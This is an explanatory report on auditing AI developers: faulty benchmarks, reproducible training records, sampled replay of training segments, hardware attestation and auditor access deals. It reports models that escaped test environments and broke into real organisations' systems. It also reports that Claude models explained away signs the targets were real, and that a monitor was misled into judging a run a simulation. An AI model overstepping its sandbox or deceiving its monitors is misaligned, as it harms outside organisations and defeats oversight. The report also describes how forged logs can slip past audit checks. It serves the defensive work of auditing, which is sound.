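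Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 percent. Removing hard but fair tasks would also raise scores, so the increase doesn't prove the models are better than they looked. Wang and colleagues tested whether their tool was flagging tasks only because agents had failed them, and report that this does not explain the additional findings from the logs.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), two AI models and two groups of people re-examined 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop software. They judged 23 of the failure verdicts (15.3 percent) to be wrong. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the scorer rejected it. In the other seven, the task was impossible, such as a question about the battery on a machine that had none. Another five logs held too little evidence to decide.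 One of the five benchmarks, WorkArena, had no wrong verdicts in 24 cases, so careful automatic scoring is possible.

### Tests with an unintended internet connection

A faulty test environment can do more harm than spoiling a score. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. An outside supplier, Irregular, had built the test environments. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had led to a misconfiguration that left the connection open. Neither company noticed until Anthropic searched 141,006 old runs, which it did after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test environment.

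That search covered runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, but it missed a set of runs that also had access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering logs for an outside review by METR, and they included a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million logs for signs such as public web addresses, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of every run, because a list based on the developer's beliefs about its set-up can leave out the runs where those beliefs were wrong.

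In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it withdrew much of that account after concluding that the models had acted recklessly and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

In August, Anthropic also published rules for outside organisations that test its models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Together with the incidents, they suggest what a reviewer should check before trusting a test of this kind:

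- **Network:** The developer or supplier tested the isolation before the evaluation, from every machine the model could use, and kept the result.
- **Scope:** The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions. It gives boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access may be false.
- **Solvability:** Someone has shown that the model can complete the task within those boundaries. Agents that meet an impossible task tend to look for other routes.
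- **Names:** No fictional target shares a name with a real organisation, as one did in the incidents.
- **Responsibility:** A written agreement says whether the developer or the supplier configures and checks the network.
- **Monitoring:** A monitor that knows the scope watches the run and can stop it.

The reviewer should also ask for the network records of outside connections, which do not depend on what the model writes. One monitor that Anthropic tested after the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 would have missed it, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation.

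### Checks before and after the run

Many of these faults are cheap to find if the developer tests the evaluation before testing the model:

```
def check_task(task):
    env = fresh_environment(task)
    for machine in env.machines:
        assert not can_reach(machine, OUTSIDE_ADDRESSES)
    assert score_of(task, reference_solution) == 1
    assert score_of(task, do_nothing) == 0
    assert score_of(task, list_every_answer) == 0
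```

The first assertion is for tests that should have no internet access. The next one runs a known correct solution, and if it fails, the task or the scorer is broken. The last two run trivial agents, which should never pass. They would have caught the flaw in the airline tasks, where an agent could also succeed by copying out the whole database. The do-nothing check will fail for any task in which the right response is to refuse, so the scorer for such a task should require the agent to tell the customer why it refused.

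Surprisingly low or high scores should also raise suspicion. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises evaluators to suspect the task or the grader before the model when every one of many attempts fails. In CVE-Bench, a hacking test, Zhu and colleagues found that agents kept passing one type of attack because they could take a shortcut to the server that recorded success.

The developer should also pin the dependencies by listing the exact version of every library. A line such as `openai==0.28` would have kept the old calls working in the benchmarks that Chu and colleagues had to repair. A container goes further by packaging the code with its libraries and system software, but only one repository in their study offered one. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) is a more recent example of good practice. It gives each task its own container, uses a separate agent for scoring, and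 reports its results against Zhu and colleagues' checklist, including the lack of a human baseline.

A shared framework saves reviewers from learning a new harness for every test. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes one called Inspect. METR moved its evaluations to Inspect from its own system, Vivaria, and then re-evaluated models so that readers could compare results on the same basis. A shared framework does not ensure that the tasks or scorers are correct, so those still need separate checks.

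Logs let others check the scores later. A useful log includes the prompt, every action and tool response, the time, the score, and the versions of the harness and scorer. For agents that work on a screen, it also needs the screenshots. It should cover every attempt, including those that crashed or that the developer chose not to count.

Published logs contain the tasks and often the answers, which may end up in the training data of later models. Some logs also contain harmful material. JailbreakBench, a widely cited safety benchmark, has a public repository with 940 successful jailbreak responses and no warning. A developer can reasonably publish the logs for a sample of tasks and show the rest to auditors.

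People should then grade a sample of the logs by hand, including both passes and failures. Suppose a model passes 300 of 500 tasks, a score of 60 percent. Hand-grading suggests that 15 percent of the 200 failures were really successes, which adds 30 tasks and raises the score to 66 percent. If it also suggests that 10 percent of the 300 passes were undeserved, that removes 30 tasks and the score returns to 60 percent. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their study can't show whether the benchmarks underrate agents overall.

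### How big a difference has to be

Even a perfect scorer gives a slightly different result on a different set of tasks. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary for this reason. For a score *p* on *n* tasks it is:

```
standard error = sqrt( p × (1 - p) / n )
               = sqrt( 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 ) = 0.05, or 5 points
```

A score of 50 percent on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points, so its 95 percent confidence interval extends about 10 points either way. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7.1 points (the square root of 5² + 5²). The scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or about 14 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

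| Number of tasks | Standard error at 50% | Difference needed between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |

These figures treat the two scores as independent. If both models attempt the same tasks, an auditor who has the result for each task can judge the difference more accurately, because only tasks that one model solved and the other failed contribute to it. Suppose model A solves 50 of 100 tasks and model B solves 60. If B alone solved 12 tasks and A alone solved 2, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points, and the 10-point lead is convincing. If B alone solved 30 and A alone solved 20, the standard error is 7 points, and the same lead could easily be luck.

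Results also vary between runs on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting that should remove most of the randomness from a model's choice of tokens. They warn that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

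Averaging five runs would cut a spread of 1.5 points to about 0.7. But a developer that ran the test five times and reported only the best result would gain about 1.7 points on average from luck, and an auditor could detect this only from a log of all five runs. Repeating the runs also doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks, which remains if the claim is about programming in general rather than these 500 problems.

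Safety tests often produce a score of zero, and the formula above then gives a standard error of zero. This is misleading because a small sample can easily miss rare misbehaviour. After 100 attempts with no misbehaviour, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true rate is still about 3 percent. Lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such attempts.

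## Recording runs and repeating them

An evaluation score applies to one set of weights. To connect those weights to the code a reviewer has read, an auditor needs a run record, a file that records the exact code, configuration, data and outputs of one training or evaluation run. The auditor also needs a way to verify the record, because the developer wrote it.

### What a run record holds

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, say a training record should cover the data, the code, the software environment, the main settings, the hardware, and the run's times, logs and outputs. The invented record below is for a fine-tuning run. It also includes the parent checkpoint and the interventions people made during the run, which an auditor needs to follow the model's history.

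```
run            chat-tune-14, 2 to 5 March 2026
code           commit 8f3a1c9, no local edits
configuration  41d7...e2  (all 612 settings, fully resolved)
data           b02e...19  (1,204,331 conversations, after filtering)
software       5e10...7c  (container, 143 packages at fixed versions)
hardware       64 H100 GPUs in 8 machines, driver 550.54
seed           42
parent         c9f4...03  (pretrain-7, step 410,000)
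interventions  step 3,200: halved the learning rate after a loss spike
               step 5,060: machine failed, restarted from step 4,900
logs           e61d...b8
output         7ab3...5f  (step 9,000, released)
last record    0c58...d1  (chat-tune-13)
```

The codes with dots in the middle are shortened hashes, which act as fingerprints of files. An auditor hashes the released weights and looks for the record that lists that hash as its output. The parent line leads to the record of the pretraining run, and so on back to the random weights that the first run started from. Developers often compress weights before release, which changes the hash, so the compression step needs its own record.

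A commit is one saved state of the code in version control. It identifies the code that ran only if nobody changed a file on the training machines without committing the change, so the program should check for uncommitted changes when it starts. Data often has no version number. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) used a data source without one, so it recorded a hash of the exact training, validation and test files, along with the versions of all 129 software packages.

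People tend not to record the interventions, but the starting configuration alone may not describe a large run, as Marin's mid-run change of architecture showed. Another example is OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights from the company Gensyn. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineering problems split the model's training into seven segments, and that the program skipped ten updates after two batches produced unusually large gradients.

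A record of an RL run also needs to include the model's attempts and their rewards, because the model produces its own training data during the run and a rerun could produce different attempts.

### What a hash can prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters, and the slightest change to the file gives an unrelated result:

```
hello   2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
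Hello   185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

If the SHA-256 hash of an auditor's copy of a dataset matches the hash in the run's record, the auditor can treat the copy as bit-for-bit identical to the dataset used in the run. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

The match does not prove that the developer trained on that dataset, because a developer could train with one filter and record the hash of another. It also does not show that the file is harmless. Tan and colleagues point out that checking that nobody has altered a model cannot rule out a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour trained into the model.

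A hash also does not show when somebody computed it. The last line of the example record helps by including the hash of the previous record. If someone changes an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. The developer could still rewrite the whole chain, so it should send the latest hash to the auditor, or publish it, during training. This is the cryptographic commitment, or sealed envelope, that Kroll and colleagues describe. A Merkle tree can combine the hashes of many checkpoints into a single value, so one commitment can cover them all. The developer can later prove that one checkpoint was in the set without handing over the others.

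Tan and colleagues also propose that developers sign each record and tie the signature to the hash of the model file, so that nobody can attach the claims to a different model. A signature identifies who made a claim, but the claim can still be false.

### Three ways to repeat a run

To test a record, somebody has to repeat some of the work. What counts as a successful repetition depends on the claim.

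| Repetition | Success means | Example of a claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | Every number matches to the last bit | This code and this data produced these weights |
| Statistically equivalent rerun | The result is within the normal spread between runs | This training method adds 20 points in mathematics |
| Independent rewrite | New code, written from the description, leads to the same conclusion | The method works, and the gain is not a quirk of one program |

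An identical rerun repeats any bugs in the code, so the averaging mistake in gradient accumulation would give the same wrong loss every time. A programmer who rewrote the loss from its mathematical definition would probably have noticed that the two losses differed, although one who borrowed code from another library might have copied the mistake.

Training twice from different random starting weights gives two different models, and both are valid. An auditor who retrains a model and gets similar scores can therefore conclude that the recipe works, but not that the developer disclosed all the training data, because a small undisclosed addition might not change the scores.

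Statistical repetition needs a rule for how close the results must be, because otherwise whoever does the rerun can call almost any result a success. The team that recorded 129 package versions trained three models for each set-up with different random seeds and relied on the results being consistent, without claiming that runs would match exactly. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, proposes that developers who cannot offer identical reruns should specify the tolerance they allow and the statistical test they will use.

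### Why the same program gives different numbers

Computers do not add decimals exactly. In Python:

```
>>> (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3
0.6000000000000001
>>> 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)
0.6
```

The computer stores each number with about 16 significant digits and rounds after every addition, so the total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Some formats common in AI training keep only two or three digits, so the differences are larger. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produces 102 different totals.

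A GPU adds many numbers at once. If it adds each partial result as soon as it is ready, the order of addition depends on small differences in timing, and the total can change from one run to the next. Most operations avoid this. A common exception in training is the backward pass of attention, which computes gradients for the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. *DASH* (2026) reports that a widely used version of attention has a mode with a fixed order, but that this mode can reduce training speed by up to 37.9 percent. The schedule proposed in *DASH* runs the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as that mode. According to *DASH*, exactly repeatable training runs are becoming standard practice in industry because they make it easier to diagnose problems such as a sudden jump in the loss.

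Sometimes a single library keeps a run from repeating exactly. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a rerun within the same process matched exactly at only 30 percent of positions, even with PyTorch's deterministic mode on. The mismatches came from one library's attention code. With that code switched off, every position matched and the program ran no slower.

### The effect of other people's requests

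Models also give different answers to the same prompt when they are only generating text, even at temperature 0, where they always pick the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the main cause is batching, not the timing of parallel additions, which many engineers had blamed. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests changes how the GPU divides up its sums, so the answer to one person's question depends slightly on how busy the server is.

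Researchers asked Qwen3, an open model with 235 billion weights, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical.

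The fix slowed inference. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a popular program for running models, built on this work. Hatta puts SGLang's overhead at about 34 percent.

Like batching, the number of GPUs a model is split over has to stay fixed. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that the same model can give different outputs when this number changes. This matters to auditors when a language model does the grading, because rerunning an evaluation with the same code and the same answers could give a different score if the grader ran on four GPUs instead of eight.

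In RL, the same differences can damage the training itself. One program generates the attempts and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when this mismatch was left uncorrected. Training went smoothly with a correction or when both programs did identical arithmetic. Developers therefore have reasons to want exact repetition even without an audit.

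### A training run that outsiders can replay

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, getting the same result again on the same machine, from reproducibility, getting it on different hardware too. Auditors rarely have the developer's machines, so they usually need reproducibility. Chips can add numbers in different orders. Some also compute *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding while others use two, and some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Different platforms also generate different random numbers from the same seed.

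For OPEN-1B, Gensyn wrote a library called RepOps that handles each of these points the same way on every chip. The team also made the order of the training data depend only on the seed and the dataset, whereas in ordinary training code it can change with the number of GPUs. The team published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An auditor's machine can replay a step by doing the work of all 48 GPUs one after another, and the hash of the result should match the published one. The audit tool runs on consumer GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple computers.

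The exact arithmetic made training about five times slower than an optimised PyTorch version. Hashing slowed it further, adding about 6 seconds to a step that typically took 28. The run took 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs. Partly because of the cost, the team trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what Ai2 used for its similar OLMo 2 1B. The team's model did worse on the same tests, averaging 25.4 against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

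Most people can't replay the whole run. From the figures above, a single H100 would need about 22 minutes for a typical step and more than three and a half years for the full run. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps. Until they do, the final hash shows only that the developer committed to one particular history, most of which nobody has confirmed. Every replay also depends on RepOps, which Gensyn calls proprietary, so a reviewer should ask whether its source is open to inspection.

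### Rerunning randomly chosen segments

An auditor can learn a lot from a small part of a run. The procedure goes like this:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and sends the auditor a hash of each one, and of the data used between them. A checkpoint here includes the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights, because the next update depends on both.
2. When the run is over, the auditor picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch between two checkpoints.
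3. For each segment, the developer hands over both checkpoints and the data, and the auditor checks them against the hashes.
4. The auditor runs the reviewed code from the first checkpoint and compares the result with the second.

If the developer used different code or extra data in that segment, the two results will differ. Suppose the developer altered a fraction *f* of the segments. A random check lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − *f*, and all *k* checks do so with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one altered segment is therefore:

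```
1 - (1 - f)^k

With f = 0.01 and k = 300:
1 - 0.99^300 = 1 - 0.049 = 0.951
```

So 300 checks are enough to catch a developer who altered 1 percent of the segments, with 95 percent probability.

| Share of segments altered | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks an audit needs barely depends on the length of the run. If the developer saved 10,000 segments, 300 checks would repeat 3 percent of the training, but with only 1,000 segments they would repeat 30 percent. Saving checkpoints more often therefore reduces the computation an audit requires.

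If only one of 10,000 segments has been altered, the method has a 3 percent chance of finding it with 300 checks. This is a serious gap because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, according to research cited by Donaghy and colleagues.

### When the formula holds

The formula assumes that the developer cannot predict the checks. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) describes a design in which the auditor draws segments after each pass through the data, so that the developer can delete the other checkpoints. But if the total number of checks is fixed, a developer who has seen them all knows that the rest of the run will not be checked. The paper suggests giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the developer cannot predict later draws from earlier ones.

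Each segment must also end with the weights that the next one starts from, and the last must end with the released model. Otherwise, a developer could submit genuine segments from one run and release the model from another. The auditor can check both conditions from the hashes alone.

Finally, an altered segment must always fail when somebody reruns it. With exact replay it almost certainly will, because any difference in the weights counts as a failure. Without exact replay, the auditor has to accept small mismatches, and a developer can hide small changes among them. Nguyen and colleagues set their tolerance by rerunning segments of their own training run and allowing ten times the largest error they saw. On one type of image model, the tolerance ranged from 5 to 84 percent of the distance the weights moved during a segment. In one faked run, the checked segment passed even though only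 the first 35 of its 50 steps were real. Earlier research also showed that a cheat can construct logs that pass such checks for less than the cost of honest training.

Their experiments otherwise fit the formula fairly well. When 10 percent of a run was fake, the formula predicted that ten checks would miss it at most 35 percent of the time, but they missed it in 31 to 49 percent of runs, depending on the model. When 30 percent was fake, they missed it in 2 to 4 percent of runs, compared with a predicted 3 percent. The models had at most 500,000 weights, and the cheats were simple. The experiments also showed why auditors can't rely on logs alone. The fake runs reused genuine training statistics with a little noise added, and none of three statistical detectors could tell them from honest runs.

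### Proofs of training data

Checking sampled stretches of training between hashed checkpoints dates back at least to *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) made it part of a plan for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) then defined a proof of training data, a procedure for convincing an auditor that particular data produced a particular set of weights.

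Choi and colleagues designed a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every segment. A model's loss on a batch of text is unusually low right after training on that text, and the effect fades. If a developer claims to have trained on some data just before a checkpoint, the auditor can measure the checkpoint's loss on 1 percent of that data and check for the dip. Checking a whole run this way would take about 1.3 percent of the compute used for the original training, plus the compute for any segments the auditor decides to rerun.

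The developer has to derive the random seed from a hash of the dataset, which prevents them from choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient data order. Changing a single bit of the data would change both.

The dip cannot reveal text that the developer never mentioned, because the auditor doesn't know what to test. Adding data to one segment made the weights move unusually far, so an auditor can use such movements to choose which segments to rerun. But small additions and backdoors go undetected. The method also does not cover RL, because nobody knows the training data in advance. This is a serious gap, since rewards are among the things auditors most need to check. SGLang's developers have since worked with another project, slime, on fully reproducible RL training, which might allow an auditor to regenerate the model's attempts as well as the weight updates.

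The software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the overhead for the developer. It takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update, adds it to a signed chain of records, and occasionally replays an update to check it. The fingerprint is designed so that a change too small to show up in it would have to touch many weights at once. For a model with 2 billion weights, the software increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. Anyone can check what went into training if the data and the model are both public. If only the weights are public, a verifier can still check that the developer did not train on the test questions.

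The fast version depends on Liu and Sharma's assumption that the developer cannot forge the behaviour of the record-signing program or extract its code, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. They protect the program by scrambling it, which may not stop a company with strong engineers and a reason to cheat.

A cryptographic proof would remove the need for this trust, since anyone could check it without rerunning anything. But these proofs are still slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion weights would need about a day per update. *OVIG* (2026) also describes such proofs as too computationally demanding for routine large-model training.

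### Evidence from the hardware

Attestation gives auditors signed evidence, collected during the run, that a particular program ran on a particular machine, so they don't have to rerun it. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor compares the signed hash with the hash of the reviewed code.

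The chip hashes the packaged program, but the auditor has read the source code, so the auditor must be able to build an identical package from that source. This is called a reproducible build, and projects such as the Debian operating system have worked on it for years. The signature covers only what the machine loaded at launch, so if the program reads its settings and data later, it must hash them and add the hashes to the evidence. Running the reviewed program on attested machines does not rule out another run elsewhere, so the evidence must also include the hash of the final weights.

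Hardware that can do this for large models is new. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), training a large model entirely inside a protected area of an ordinary processor is often impractical, because the work needs fast GPUs. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) called scale the main limitation, because protected GPUs could not yet work together and leading developers train on hundreds or thousands of GPUs. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypts the links between several GPUs, though still far fewer than a whole training cluster contains.

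The slowdown seems modest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports less than 7 percent for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion, but both figures are for generating text, not training.

Attestation and replay can also work together. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recomputes sampled blocks of a training run inside protected hardware, so the training itself can use ordinary GPUs. Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware attestation for the most demanding of their four audit levels, which is meant to catch deliberate deception, and put proof-of-training logs one level below. In January 2026 they thought the lower of these two levels might become feasible in early 2027 and the higher in late 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily.

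### What outsiders can repeat, and at what price

Fully open releases such as OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia let an outsider search the data, rerun the tests and, with enough GPUs, train a similar model. Pythia's developers also published the exact order of the data, so Choi and colleagues could try their memory test on models they had not trained. But Donaghy and colleagues point out that someone who follows one of these recipes exactly will still get slightly different weights, so an outsider can't prove that the released data alone produced the released model. OPEN-1B allows this check, but only for the pretraining of a small model.

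The common definitions of open-source AI do not require a repeated run to produce identical weights either. The Open Source Initiative requires enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Hatta notes that even the highest tier of the Linux Foundation's framework, which calls for raw data, intermediate checkpoints and logs, does not guarantee identical weights.

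Large files are another obstacle. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which describes a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, comes with 1,689 source files but leaves out 172 large files of checkpoints and training states. A reader can check that the records are consistent, but needs the missing files and a compatible GPU to repeat the audits.

For frontier models, a full rerun costs about as much as the original. Choi and colleagues calculated that a government that reran everything would need as much computing power as all developers combined. Hatta thinks it is unrealistic to demand exact reproduction of a trillion-weight model at 2026 prices.

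Sampling is far cheaper. In a hypothetical run that lasts 100 days, costs $100 million and has 10,000 segments, each segment is about 14 minutes of work for the whole cluster, so checking 300 of them takes three days and costs about $3 million. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at either of their two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year in total.

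The larger expense may be exact arithmetic, because the developer has to use it for the entire run, not just the checked segments. A fivefold slowdown like OPEN-1B's would raise the $100 million to about $500 million. Even the 37.9 percent loss of speed that *DASH* reports as a worst case would add about $60 million. A developer can avoid this expense by accepting approximate replay, but then the auditor has to allow a tolerance that someone could exploit to cheat.

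The checkpoints also take a lot of storage. In OPEN-1B's format, a full checkpoint takes about 10 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs 10 terabytes per checkpoint and 100 petabytes for all 10,000. If the auditor instead selects segments during the run, giving each an independent 3 percent chance, the developer can delete the other checkpoints and keep about 6 petabytes. The chance that 100 altered segments all escape selection stays at about 5 percent.

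The auditor also needs machines that can run a segment. Choi and colleagues suggest a method for auditors without a large cluster. The developer reruns the chosen segment on its own machines and saves checkpoints at much shorter intervals. The auditor then picks one of the shorter pieces, and the two repeat this until the piece is small enough for the auditor to run.

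## Giving auditors access while protecting secrets

Auditors can read or rerun only the code that a developer gives them, and developers have commercial reasons to share little. Training code is also easier to leak than model weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a developer can protect the weights by limiting how much data leaves its network. A million lines of code take up only about 40 megabytes, and the most valuable part may be a method that a visitor could memorise and explain to a rival in a sentence. Developers therefore protect code with contracts and supervision as well as technical barriers.

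### From written answers to employee-like accounts

Suppose a developer claims that no grader in its training pipeline reads the model's chain of thought. The table shows how an auditor might test this claim under five forms of access, starting with the most restricted.

| Form of access | What the auditor could find | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Gaps and contradictions in the developer's account | Only what the developer writes down |
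| A program that reads the code and reports back | Every function that builds a grader's input, if the program works | Details that slip into its report |
| Supervised reading on company machines | The line that passes the reasoning to a grader, if the auditor opens the right file | Whatever the auditor remembers |
| An account limited to agreed models and dates | Reasoning in the prompts that graders received in those runs | Code, data and model outputs from those runs |
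| An employee-like account | Graders that are on nobody's list, and warnings that somebody dismissed | Plans and methods unrelated to the audit |

Written answers can be useful to auditors. METR's questions helped uncover the earliest of Anthropic's chain-of-thought leaks. For a later review of one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But developers can only answer from what they know. Anthropic did not know about its largest leak while it was training the affected models, so if asked then, it would probably have given a sincere but wrong answer.

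Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. In this example, a language model on the developer's machines could search all the code for functions that build a grader's input and report only what each one passes to the grader. The auditor would have to trust the model, but could test it by planting a leak in a copy of the code and checking whether the model reports it.

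METR and Redwood Research tried supervised reading in a pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Both researchers had an escort on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. Two people can read only a small part of a large codebase in three weeks, so they need someone to point them to the right files.

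Embedded evaluators are auditors who work inside the developer temporarily, with access to its internal systems. Some have accounts limited to agreed questions, while others have nearly the same access as an employee. A limited account is enough only if the developer knows which runs matter, and it may not. For example, Anthropic's first search for tests with an open internet connection missed some.

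### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly apply only to a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI, meaning models within about a year of the state of the art. They wanted the most advanced developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. Audits at that level use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

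The embedded arrangements that developers announced in autumn 2026 seem closest to AAL-2. Even with accounts like an employee's, auditors would not reach the top two levels, because reading a file on the developer's servers is no substitute for replayed segments or hardware evidence.

### Seven security risks, applied to code

Giving auditors access creates risks for the developer. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to map these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. Their matrix combines six types of access with seven categories of risk and gives each combination an indicative severity rating. The types of access range from sending queries to a model to accessing its internals, its data and the computers it runs on.

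Their summary of the matrix does not list source code as a separate type, but the seven categories apply fairly easily to a code review. The examples and controls below are illustrations.

| RUSI category | How it could happen in a code review | A possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | A settings file contains the password to the server that holds the weights | Remove passwords before sharing code |
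| Capability reconstruction | A rival learns the training recipe and builds a similar model | Show the most sensitive files to one or two auditors, on site |
| Model manipulation | The auditor's account can change the training code | Allow reading only, and provide a separate copy to run |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | The code of a safety filter shows how to get around it | Publish such details only after a repair |
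| Accidental exposure | The auditor's notes are on a badly configured server | Keep notes on the developer's devices |
| Credential compromise | Somebody steals the auditor's login | Make the login work only on company devices |
| Access persistence | The account still works after the review | Set an expiry date for every account |

Hurel and colleagues base their controls on established security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and planning as if an attacker were already inside. They sort the controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

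The ratings are expert judgements, not counts of past leaks, and come mainly from three workshops and individual consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project, and staff from AI companies took part in the workshops. Hurel and colleagues say their list of risks is not exhaustive. They left out open models and reviews by government regulators.

Auditors' own systems can be a weak point. METR (2026) described two incidents in an August security update. In March, attackers stole a key for paid access to public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses.

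Company devices would have protected a developer's code from both attacks. But a developer that controls the device may be able to see which files the auditor opens and what the auditor writes, so the contract should state who may see those records. A security team could keep them without sharing them with the engineers under review.

### What the 2026 agreements allow

After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* The terms were very narrow. The researchers worked on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information in their report.

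OpenAI's programme of November 2026 goes further. It signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, and its announcement, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes, lists source code among the resources they may receive, along with checkpoints, training and evaluation data, and documentation. What each one gets depends on its task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks:

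- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will run two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest RL run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations of its models after the main training.
- Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training runs, to help with debugging and alignment.

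METR's task is probably the closest to a review of reward code. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its work is partly a service to OpenAI, whose researchers are its main audience.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. The first does narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. The second gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third, which has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

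The table compares three of these arrangements.

| | OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI and Apollo Research | Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|---|---|
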